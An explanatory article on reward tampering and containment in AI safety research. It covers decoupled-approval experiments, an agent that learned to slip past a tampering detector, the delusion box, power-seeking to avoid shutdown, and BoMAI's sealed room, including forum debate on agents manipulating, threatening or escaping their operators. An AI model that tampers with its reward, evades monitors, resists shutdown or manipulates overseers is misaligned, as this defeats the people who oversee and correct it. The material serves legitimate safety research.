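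The main task was to collect apples. Small apples gave a reward of 1, and a large one gave 10. The large apple was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking it ended the episode, so the best plan was to pick up the small apples first.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared several agents on this task. Some learned from approval, an overseer's score for how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. These agents choose the action with the highest expected approval and don't plan ahead themselves. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer to score the other, and learns only from that score.

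Suppose the overseer scores honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever the blocks show next. An agent that receives feedback on its own action gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it tampers 20% of the time. Tampering then raises the average reading by 2, whichever action the agent asks about. Questions about working return 3 on average and questions about tampering return 2, so the agent learns to work. The gap stays at 1 however often it tampers. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action.

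They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximizer | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
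| Reward maximizer with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate at which agents bump into them by accident. The best decoupled agent had the same rate. Approval without decoupling removed most of the tampering, because an agent that doesn't plan ahead will tamper when it has the opportunity but won't seek one out.

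The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. But the new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The proof doesn't cover what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only for questions about themselves. One example is talking the overseer into approving of manipulation. If tampering in the example above adds 10 only when the question is about tampering, then working brings 1 and tampering brings 10 multiplied by the probability that the agent tampers. Once that probability exceeds 10%, tampering looks better than working, and the agent does more of it. A capable agent dealing with people would have many such actions available.

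The overseer in these experiments was also a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human overseer would have to judge actions without seeing their results. *MONA* (2025) uses approval to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, and shows that its success depends heavily on where the approval comes from. If the overseer lets the agent carry out its whole plan and bases approval on the final reward, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

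### Where the agent gets a function to run

Current-reward-function optimization requires a reward function that the agent can run on states it predicts, such as a program that counts diamonds in a grid. If the reward comes from a person pressing a button, the agent can't observe how that person would respond to a predicted state, so it has to learn a model of the reward from past examples and use that instead.

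Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested agents of this kind on four grid worlds and three simulated robots. When their agent receives a reward that its model didn't predict, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores the behavior of both copies with its present reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10 when it is really worth −1. The present model still scores rocks at −1, so the agent rejects the experiences that would teach it to use the switch.

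The method did about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, though training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. A simpler agent that froze its reward model and optimized against it matched training on the true reward in five of the seven. This agent exploited errors in the frozen model. In one run, its predicted return rose far above any achievable return while its real performance collapsed.

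The agent also needs early experience that is free of tampering. In the grid worlds, the researchers provided this by removing the opportunity to tamper. They tried skipping this stage in one grid world, and the agent did no better than a standard learner. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they were unlikely to trigger the false rewards. It is less clear how to collect such experience for an agent that can find ways to tamper that its designers haven't thought of.

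If a bad change is made to the reward function, an agent with this design will defend it or build on it, since the altered function is now the present one. This matters for agents that rewrite their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such agents pass altered evaluation code from one version to the next, so the damage can accumulate.

The design also doesn't stop an agent from falsifying the inputs to its reward function. In one of the grid worlds, an agent waters tomatoes, and putting a bucket on its head makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method of Opryshko and colleagues worked there only because they gave the agent predictions that tracked the real tomatoes. In the example of the magic box and the camera, suppose the present reward function is a program that reads digits from the camera's image. It gives a reward of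 1 to a predicted future in which a sheet of paper with a 1 on it covers the lens, so the agent has an incentive to fetch the paper even though it has none to edit the program. If the agent instead learns its reward function from past rewards, the distal and proximal models fit those rewards equally well, and the agent is exempt from the argument only if it happens to settle on the distal model.

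## Agents with a known utility function, and agents that infer one from people

A chess program's goal is written in its code. The program can work out from the rules whether a position is checkmate, so nobody has to signal that it has won. Cohen told Hear This Idea that programs such as AlphaZero, usually called reinforcement learners, might be better classed as optimal control, where the agent knows the effects of its actions in advance. Outside board games, designers can also give an agent a utility function, written in advance, that scores possible histories or states of the world. An agent with such a function has no reward to seize, but it may still have a reason to deceive its own sensors, depending on what the function scores.

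### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device that gives an agent complete control over what it observes. With each action, the agent also sends the device a program d, and if the world produces the observation e, the agent receives d(e). At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four ideal planners would use the device.

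For a reinforcement learner, the reward is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace it with a constant 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r its average reward when it doesn't use the box. Using the box yields more than P per step. Not using it yields less than Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.7, this threshold is about 0.77.

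The goal-seeking agent has a utility function from the beginning, but the function tests only whether its observations show success. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If honest work takes ten steps and the agent can fake the right observations in three, it uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or less than 1%. Specifying the goal in advance therefore doesn't prevent faking if the goal is defined by observations.

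The prediction-seeking agent gains utility by correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations it can't predict, has a reason to stay out. The box's output can't be more complex than the box's program, so the agent can learn more from the world outside.

Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can alter the agent's code. The reinforcement learner has to fake only its reward, so it can keep watching the world for threats. They argue that in a simplified case it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The goal-seeking agent usually has to fake everything it sees, so it may first seek safety, for instance by hiding or eliminating threats.

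### Scoring the inferred state of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then applies its utility function to the states in that model. Let h be the history, q the model that best explains it, and z a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The utility of the history is

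u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Each possible course of events counts in proportion to its probability, given everything the agent has done and seen.

In the example of the magic box and the camera, suppose the utility function scores the number on the box, which is 0.7. If the agent held a paper with a 1 on it over the lens, it would still infer that the box showed about 0.7, because the history includes its actions and it would know it had covered the lens. The agent would gain nothing and could no longer see whether its work was raising the number.

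Hibbard worked through two small examples. In one, a hidden bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent scores 1 whenever it has correctly guessed the next value. If it watches the bit, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, as in a delusion box, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5. In the other example, the agent has to guess a bit it never observes directly, and overwriting its observations again makes its guesses worse.

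In both examples the agent scores points for knowing something, so it benefits from clear observations. Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model doesn't need to keep observing. Such an agent would have no particular reason to avoid the delusion box, though it would gain nothing by using it.

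Belief-based rewards apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with a reward function's inputs as a separate problem from rewriting the function. Their design principle for input tampering is to give the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world as input, instead of the latest observation. If b(s) is the probability the agent gives state s, and R(s) is the reward for that state, the belief-based reward can be the average Σ_s b(s)R(s).

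An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect to raise this average by misleading itself, because the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, always equals what it predicts now. This no longer holds if the agent can make itself update incorrectly. If it covered the lens and then erased its memory of doing so, it would later believe that the box showed a 1, and its reward would rise. To prevent this, designers can have the agent score each plan by the states it now predicts, rather than by what it will later believe about them.

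### Matching the goal to a learned model

Someone has to write the utility function that an agent is given. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a superintelligent machine will do what its designers programmed it to do, which may be a poor match for what they intended. He imagines a system tasked with curing cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from the body. That description doesn't specify what the system may do to obtain laboratories and test subjects.

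The function must also use terms that the agent can find in its own model of the world. For chess, designers can write both the model and the goal. Hibbard argues that they couldn't define a model-based utility function for an environment they knew nothing about. The physical world lies between these two cases. Designers might specify that utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and supply text and images that help the agent find John Smith and his health in whatever model it learns. The agent can't do this until it has a model, so Hibbard first gives his agents the goal of learning about their environment and has them switch to the intended goal later.

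The search may find nothing or several things. In the example of the hidden bit, the goal referred to "the environment variable that is observed", which had to match the bit itself and not the agent's reading of it. The agent could tell the two apart because it had experimented with overwriting the reading for a step or two. When it stopped, the old value came back, so something other than the reading must have stored it.

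In the camera example, "the number on the box" might match either the number the box displays or the digits in the camera's image. If the agent settles on the digits, it has a proximal goal and will cover the lens. Unlike when the reward is learned, no experiment pushes the agent toward the wrong answer, because covering the lens brings no reward that would refute the distal reading. But if the agent starts with the wrong match, it has no reason to look for a better one.

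A good match can also stop working when the agent's model changes, a problem known as ontology change. An early model might represent John Smith as a single object with a property called health. A later, more accurate model might contain only cells and chemical reactions, so the agent would have to decide which patterns among them count as John Smith being healthy. Hibbard accepts that matches may change as an agent learns, and that an agent that can't find a match may fail or have to keep searching.

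Such changes are likely for any agent that acts in the real world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent called Emmy who is part of the universe she is trying to understand. She is smaller than the universe, so she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. She has to use simplified models, and may later need one that divides the world up differently.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* plays down the need for an accurate model, arguing that agents without one will suffer much simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This argument is fair for errors that hinder the agent's own goal, since a more capable agent would correct them. A wrong match instead changes the goal, so the agent can fully achieve the new one, and greater capability makes the outcome worse.

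### Seeking power for a known goal

An agent with a known utility function may still try to take control of the world. *Convergence Towards World-Models* defines power-seeking as a tendency to move toward states from which an agent could do best on average across a range of possible goals. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we score all four outcomes at random between 0 and 1, being switched off is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the other three is worth 0.75. The agent does best by staying on in three out of four such scorings.

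The agent whose goal is John Smith's health has similar reasons to stay switched on and to acquire money, laboratories and computers. Hibbard notes that a model-based utility function may motivate an agent to increase its ability to observe its environment. Over a long horizon, such an agent might secure its sensors and power supply against people as thoroughly as a reward-seeking agent would secure its reward. A chess program doesn't do this because its model contains only the board, so it seeks power only over squares and pieces.

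*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* treats agents with known goals as a more serious concern than reinforcement learners. It suggests that a reinforcement learner may hijack its reward and never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. Cohen's argument, however, implies that an advanced reinforcement learner would protect its hardware very well.

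### Learning a utility function from people

Designers who can't write the right utility function might let the agent work it out. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed value learners, which keep a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. The value of a history h is the average

Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

where P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given that history. Since the agent's actions are part of h, this kind of learning can be riggable. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described an indifferent agent that has no reason to manipulate what it learns.

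In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes what people do, infers the goals that would explain it, and then pursues those goals itself. Suppose an assistant assigns probability 0.5 to its user wanting tea and 0.5 to the user wanting coffee. A user who wants tea fills the kettle with probability 0.9, and one who wants coffee does so with probability 0.2. If the user fills the kettle, the probability that the user wants tea rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

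In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this kind of inference into a two-player game, now often called an assistance game. A person and a robot both act, and the person's reward function determines the reward for both, but at first only the person knows that function. As *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* explains, the person can act to inform the robot, whereas earlier methods learned from a fixed record of behavior. In the example, the user might hold up a tea bag. The robot in turn has a reason to make it easy for the person to inform it.

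### Could the agent interfere with the evidence?

Cohen thinks that inverse reinforcement learning faces much the same problem as learning from rewards, because human actions also reach the agent through a physical process, such as a camera and a wire. On a distal model, people chose their actions to do things that were generally good for them. On a proximal model, they chose them so that human-like actions would be entered into the machine that houses the agent, since their actions reliably had that effect too. An agent that adopted the proximal model would take over the machine to make sure that human-like actions kept arriving.

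The usual reply is that the agent uses its observations only as evidence about the goal, so it can't gain by faking them. Suppose the assistant made its camera show a filled kettle whatever the user did. It would know that the image was equally likely whether the user wanted tea or coffee, so it would learn nothing from it. Its probability that the user wanted tea would stay at 0.5, and it would bring the right drink half the time. With an honest camera, it brings the right drink 85% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8).

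This calculation allows for only two goals, tea and coffee. Cohen is concerned about a third, that the user wants human-like actions to reach the machine. His argument requires the agent to consider this goal and give it a non-negligible probability. He concedes that an agent is somewhat more likely to find the proximal model implausible here than in the case of rewards. One reason may be that an agent can't predict which actions are human-like without modeling ordinary human goals, so the proximal model has to contain most of the distal one and more. Another may be that people made tea long before anyone recorded them doing it.

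It is also less clear what experiment would show which account of the goal is right. When a reward-seeking agent covers the lens, the number it receives refutes the distal model. An agent that fakes a record of human behavior receives no reward, so the result doesn't settle the question. Cohen says only that the agent would have a similar incentive to run a test and that the test would look slightly different. But an agent that can't settle the question may still cause trouble. Like the agent that no longer sees its reward, it would serve both goals at once, and it might seize the machine if doing so did little harm to the distal goal.

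The reply also assumes that the agent has a correct account of how people's behavior reflects their goals, as in direct learning, and of how that behavior turns into what the agent observes, including when its sensors are faulty. *CIRL Wireheading* gives an example in which the agent lacks the second account. The agent can be in either of two states, and in one it sees its supervisor's actions correctly. In the other, which the supervisor dislikes, the supervisor tries to leave, but the agent misreads this as an attempt to stay. The agent assumes that its observations are sound unless it has evidence to the contrary, so it concludes that the supervisor prefers the bad state and stays there permanently.

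The agent in this example ends up in the bad state by mistake, without trying to fool itself, though the result looks the same to the supervisor. The post suggests that trusting an estimate only when several sources support it may help somewhat, but a group of corrupted states that agree with one another would defeat this. A commenter replied that an agent will converge on the right values if people act exactly according to their preferences and the agent observes them correctly. Drugs or propaganda could break the first condition, and images that fool neural networks could break the second.

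An assistant might also interfere with what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies the trade-offs for an assistant that can do this. Even an assistant that shares a person's goal may withhold information if it expects the person to make worse decisions with it.

Even when every observation is accurate, the agent can misunderstand why people act as they do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that thinks she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

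They prove that a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. Their agent moves among three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward, say 20. From the common state, it has a small chance per step of reaching the means, say 1 in 100. From the means, it can stay or go on to the end, which returns it to the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the agent has wrongly learned that the means is worth 1, staying there appears to earn 1 per step, and the full cycle only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays at the means forever and really earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

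A common method of learning rewards from human choices produces this error. It assumes that people choose between two short pieces of behavior by comparing the rewards within them, but people also consider what each is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with these likely consequences in mind, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant, given enough data. People work hard to get money and influence because these are useful for many other things. An agent that learned to value them for their own sake would seek power even if it had never interfered with the evidence.

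## Agents sealed in a room with their operator for one episode

An agent that learns its goal from rewards might still be safe if controlling the outside world could never bring it any reward that it counts. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a theoretical agent based on this idea. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that, under certain assumptions, BoMAI would eventually do its tasks at least as well as a human and have no incentive to shape the outside world. They call an agent with no such incentive unambitious. They refined the design in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

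### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each action is text shown on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and the agent receives 0 for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if the operator stays. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

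The argument that this agent has no use for power outside the room has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all of that episode's rewards.
4. So no change to the outside world can help the agent get more of the reward it is maximizing.

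In a causal influence diagram of this setup, no path runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards of the same episode. Cohen told Hear This Idea that such a secure room would probably violate the fifth assumption of the 2022 argument, which is that the agent can gain control of the outside world. BoMAI can influence the world through what the operator does after leaving, but too late to affect any reward it tries to maximize.

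Older proposals for boxing an AI put only the machine in the box and let it talk to somebody outside. Cohen considers that person a massive hole in the box, because the agent could persuade them to act in the world on its behalf while it was still collecting reward. Sealing the operator in with the machine closes the hole, but the operator has to come out eventually for anyone else to benefit. Suppose the agent persuades the operator to install a program outside that will set all its rewards to 1 from the next day. An agent that counts the next day's rewards would gain a great deal from this, but BoMAI would gain nothing because it doesn't count them. The design therefore needs both the room and the short horizon.

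Cohen and colleagues also sketched how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between layers. A metal cage around the outside blocks electromagnetic signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams and can't reach the computer. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole setup, killing the operator. The researchers consider the job less dangerous than coal mining, and think a nation or a large company could afford the room. They also worked out whether an operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, and concluded that a human body stops only about one every few years.

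Cohen invited criticism of an early draft in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). One commenter would not trust any such room to hold a superintelligent agent, because the agent might understand physics better than its builders and find a channel they hadn't blocked. Cohen replied that other ways of sending information probably don't exist, and that if they do, a person and a computer with a limited supply of energy probably couldn't use them. Greater capability threatens the design most directly here, because the four-step argument fails if the agent can affect the outside world during the episode.

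### How BoMAI plans and explores

BoMAI uses Bayes' rule to update the weights of its world-models based on everything it saw in earlier episodes. At the start of each episode it picks the single most probable model, whereas the agents in the 2022 argument average over many. It then follows the policy that this model predicts will earn the most reward by the end of the episode.

BoMAI also has to learn what happens when it does something unfamiliar. Letting a very curious agent choose its own experiments would be dangerous. Cohen said in the forum discussion that such an agent would have to try killing everyone to make sure this was not "a weird cheat code". BoMAI instead hands some episodes over to a human mentor, who chooses every action in them. The mentor and the operator are different people.

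The probability that the mentor leads an episode is

p = min(1, η × IG)

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose, and IG is the information the agent expects to gain from watching the mentor. It measures this by how far it expects its beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy to move, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose the agent is undecided between two equally likely hypotheses, and one episode with the mentor would settle the question. The expected gain is then ln 2, or about 0.69. With η = 0.5, the mentor leads the episode with probability 0.35. Once the agent is 99% sure of the answer, the expected gain is only about 0.056 and the probability falls to about 0.03.

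### What the theorems promise about performance

The performance results assume that the agent starts by giving positive probability to the true world-model and to the mentor's true policy, and that its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is finite. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities over all episodes is finite.

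The mentor leads an episode with probability p, so the episode's expected information gain is at least p × IG, where IG is the expected gain if the mentor leads. Since p is at most η × IG, this is at least p²/η. Over all episodes, the agent can't expect to gain more information than it lacked at the start, so under its own beliefs the expected sum of p² is at most η times its initial entropy. Dividing this limit by the prior probability of the truth gives a bound that holds in the real world. With η = 0.5, an entropy of 20 and a prior probability of one in a million for the truth, the bound is 10 million. The sum is finite, but the theorem gives little idea of how soon the agent will stop needing help.

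It also doesn't imply that the mentor can ever leave permanently. For example, if the mentor led episode i with probability 1/i, the squares of these probabilities would add up to about 1.6. The mentor would lead about 7 of the first thousand episodes and 14 of the first million, and would keep returning at longer and longer intervals. The designers can dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with the agent, but they then lose the guarantee that the agent will keep improving.

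As exploration falls toward zero, the agent's predictions become accurate for both the mentor's policy and its own, so in the limit BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Suppose the mentor's true average is 8 and the model's estimates are off by at most 0.1. The model then predicts at least 7.9 for the mentor. The agent chooses the policy with the highest prediction, so its choice is also predicted to earn at least 7.9 and actually earns at least 7.8. The possible shortfall of 0.2 shrinks to 0 as the errors do.

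Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to do far better than this minimum, because people learn only a fraction of what they could from their observations. They speculate that, given enough data about cancer, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor was not good at studying cancer.

### Rewards in the computer's memory

The four-step argument describes how the room works, but an agent acts on the model it has learned. Cohen and colleagues found that an accurate model might still give BoMAI a reason to interfere with the outside world. When an episode ends, its rewards sit in the computer's memory, where somebody could later change them. The agent might therefore consider two hypotheses, that its reward is the number the operator enters or that it is the number the computer's memory holds at some later time. Both fit the data equally well as long as nobody has tampered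 with the memory. These are again a distal and a proximal model, with a memory cell in place of the camera.

Suppose honest work would earn a reward of 0.7, and the agent thinks it has a 90% chance of tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that will later change the stored reward to 1. If the trick fails, the stored reward is 0. On the stored-reward model, the trick has an expected reward of 0.9, so the agent prefers it to honest work. On the other model, the trick earns nothing because the reward is final when the operator enters it.

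BoMAI plans with only its most probable model, so the stored-reward model does no harm while it ranks second. If that model ever ranks first, even by a small margin, the agent will act on it alone. Cohen and colleagues take this as a warning that even a correct causal diagram doesn't guarantee good behavior.

A commenter on the forum suggested another such hypothesis. The agent might suppose that its reward comes from a randomly chosen run of the current episode, and try to get people to run many more copies in which it scores well. Cohen replied that this has the same form as the stored-reward model, because the operator would have to leave the room to start the copies.

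### A prior that penalizes memory

To keep such models from ranking first, BoMAI gives a model a lower starting weight the more memory it needs during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes its predicted observations and rewards on a third. It does its calculations on two work tapes, one limited to ℓ cells and one unlimited. It can move along the unlimited tape only between episodes, when it can't write predictions.

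In the 2019 version, the prior weight of a model is proportional to

s^ℓ

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. (A separate factor depends on the particular machine.) The smaller s is, the harsher the penalty. The 2021 version also counts the memory in the machine's internal states. A machine with n states has a weight proportional to

s^(ℓ + log₂ n) / (n² N_n)

where N_n is the number of machines with n states. Doubling the number of states counts as one more cell, because it gives the machine the same amount of extra memory.

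The penalty relies on the door being sealed. Nothing that happens outside during an episode can affect what happens in the room, so an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen and compute the changes between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized. But a stored-reward model has to compute what the operator will do after leaving, and how that will affect the computer, before it can predict a reward, so it must do this within the episode's limited memory.

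For example, suppose a room model needs 100 cells to predict what the operator will enter, and a stored-reward model needs 120. Suppose also that the stored-reward model has a simpler program, which gives it 1,000 times as much weight before the memory penalty. The table shows the effect of the penalty:

| Penalty s | Cost of the 20 extra cells | Weight of the stored-reward model relative to the room model |
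|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Divides its weight by about 8 | About 122 times as much |
| 0.5 | Divides its weight by about 1 million | About 1,000 times less |

The agent plans with the stored-reward model when s = 0.9 and with the room model when s = 0.5. Evidence will not reverse either ranking as long as the two models make the same predictions.

A harsh penalty also slows learning. Suppose a cruder model of the room needs only 60 cells. With s = 0.5, it starts with 2^40 (about a trillion) times the weight of the accurate room model. If it gives the events of each episode half the probability that the accurate model does, its lead halves with each episode, and the accurate model overtakes it after 40 episodes. With s = 0.1, this takes 133 episodes. The accurate model eventually gains more weight because the penalty applies only once, while the evidence accumulates.

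### The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the feature of the real world that it treats as reward doesn't depend on events outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode helped cause. The number the operator enters is such a feature, but the number in memory a year later does depend on those events.

The Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true world-model does. A model is accurate if its predictions for the agent's actual policy stay close to the truth over the whole future. The reasoning is that any accurate model has to represent the room, and representing outside events as well takes extra memory.

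The proof combines this assumption with two other facts: the most probable model eventually becomes accurate, and if the penalty is harsh enough, then with high probability it eventually uses no more memory than the true model. From that point on, the agent can't be using an accurate model that isn't benign, because such a model would need too much memory. The resulting theorem, eventual benignity, is that as s approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

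Nobody knows how small s would have to be in practice, since that depends on how much memory the true world-model needs. In the forum discussion of an earlier prior, which penalized computing time, a commenter asked how anyone could find a setting that made the agent both safe and useful. Cohen suggested starting with a harsh penalty and relaxing it gradually. The commenter objected that designers who didn't know how wide the safe range was might go past it, and that they couldn't safely learn by trial and error. The same difficulty remains when the penalty is on memory.

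Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption on a public leaderboard of programs that solve simple control problems, such as balancing a pole. For ten problems, they compared the number of variables that describe the state with the width of the smallest neural network that performed better than average. Problems with more variables generally had wider networks. But the two largest problems each had 24 variables, and their networks were 400 and 1,600 units wide. Network width is also an indirect measure of the memory needed to predict an environment. And they never compared a problem with a larger one that contained it, which is the case that matters for BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to have settled the question.

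### Before the limit

The theorem doesn't rule out a disaster in an early episode. The Space Requirements Assumption covers only accurate models, so a crude model that isn't benign could need less memory than the true one and rank first for a while.

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this is unlikely. Episodes led by the mentor could easily teach the agent that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They expect it to learn this quickly, long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but an agent that learns from text might know a lot about the outside world from the start.

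The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano commented on the forum that safety in the limit is easier to prove than Cohen had suggested, assuming nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. Whenever the agent acts on the stored-reward model and tampers with its memory, the two models make different predictions and the wrong one loses weight. The agent can therefore make this mistake only a finite number of times, even without a special prior. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that the agent rejects the bad model without ever testing it. The penalty serves this purpose, but the theorem puts no limit on the harm that could occur before the agent becomes unambitious.

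Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that the most probable model might contain a simulation of intelligent aliens. The aliens would predict the operator accurately until the agent relied on them, then use the agent's output to manipulate people. Cohen once estimated a chance of about one in five that such a model would dominate the earlier prior, which he later replaced. The memory penalty counts against a model that has to simulate aliens during the episode, but the Space Requirements Assumption takes for granted, among other things, that the penalty is large enough.

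Nobody could run BoMAI, because satisfying the performance assumptions would require it to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives, then search every possible plan for the episode. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, the simple theoretical method for playing perfect chess that came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero. They hope designers of practical agents can borrow its safety features, but each approximation would need its own analysis, and Cohen conceded on the forum that a shortcut might break the safety result.

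### Persuading the operator

Inside the room, BoMAI has a strong incentive to manipulate the operator, who gives its rewards. It earns the most reward by giving answers that convince the operator, and true answers help only as far as the operator can recognize them. Cohen first called the agent "benign" but changed the word to "unambitious" after Wei Dai pointed out that it would hack the operator's mind for maximum reward if it could.

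Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks the agent whether to seek emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the agent will say no, because the episode ends if the operator rushes to hospital, and the agent then gets a reward of 0 for all the remaining steps. Wei Dai later suggested letting the operator enter one total reward for the episode, so that the agent has no reason to prolong it. The agent would still benefit from giving answers that please the operator.

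Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be harder than most tasks. If it turned out to be easy, he said, the designers could add a second person who watches the operator for signs of hypnosis and can end the episode. He mainly argued that they could keep adjusting the setup until it worked, because a deceived operator is not a catastrophe. In the interview, he said the damage would be limited to the operator's brain.

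The commenter thought such adjustments might make the agent more dangerous. On this view, BoMAI is safe because it has an easy way to get full reward, so making the operator harder to manipulate would push it toward other methods, such as breaking out of the room. Cohen replied that the agent is safe because it has no goals outside the room, which is true only if the room is secure. They therefore disagree about whether anyone can build a room that would contain an agent with a strong reason to escape.

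Wei Dai also doubted that the damage would be limited to the operator. To get generous rewards, an agent might teach the operator a worldview that feels deeply insightful, and the operator might leave the room and spread it. Bad but very persuasive ideas could do lasting harm to humanity even if the agent never intended them to spread. Cohen thought this would be a surprising accident, since nothing in the agent's goal selects for ideas that spread or do harm. Wei Dai answered that repeated attempts to block manipulation make the accident more likely, because each one gives the agent a chance to find another form of manipulation.

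The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent this by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator realizes what the agent is doing, but it means discarding whatever else the episode produced.

### What the operator can carry out of the room

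BoMAI can't run a factory or treat a patient. Cohen acknowledged to Hear This Idea that it can only be useful through what the person talking to it understands. On the forum he gave the example of a cancer researcher who enters the room, asks for a research proposal, and leaves to test it. If the proposal fails, the researcher returns knowing more and is harder to fool. Researchers can also use a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal. Wei Dai objected that this counterargument would itself be optimized to sound good, so researchers would need another episode to check it, and the tree of arguments would grow exponentially.

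To get more reliable answers, Cohen and colleagues propose putting two agents in the room to debate a yes-or-no question. One receives the reward if the operator answers yes and the other if the operator answers no, and both lose if the door opens early. They hope a capable opponent will expose false arguments. A commenter pointed out that an agent about to lose could claim that its opponent was hacking the operator's mind. If the claim was true, the operator couldn't safely listen to the opponent's reply.

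In another variant, the agent tries to make the operator better at prediction. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states a probability for it. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome. If the event occurs, the agent scores −0.11 if the operator said 90% and −2.3 if the operator said 10%. The outcome becomes known only after the episode, but the agent's world-models treat it as independent of the agent's actions, so the agent has no incentive to try to rig it. The design would still need the sealed room, since otherwise the agent might replace the operator with a better forecaster.

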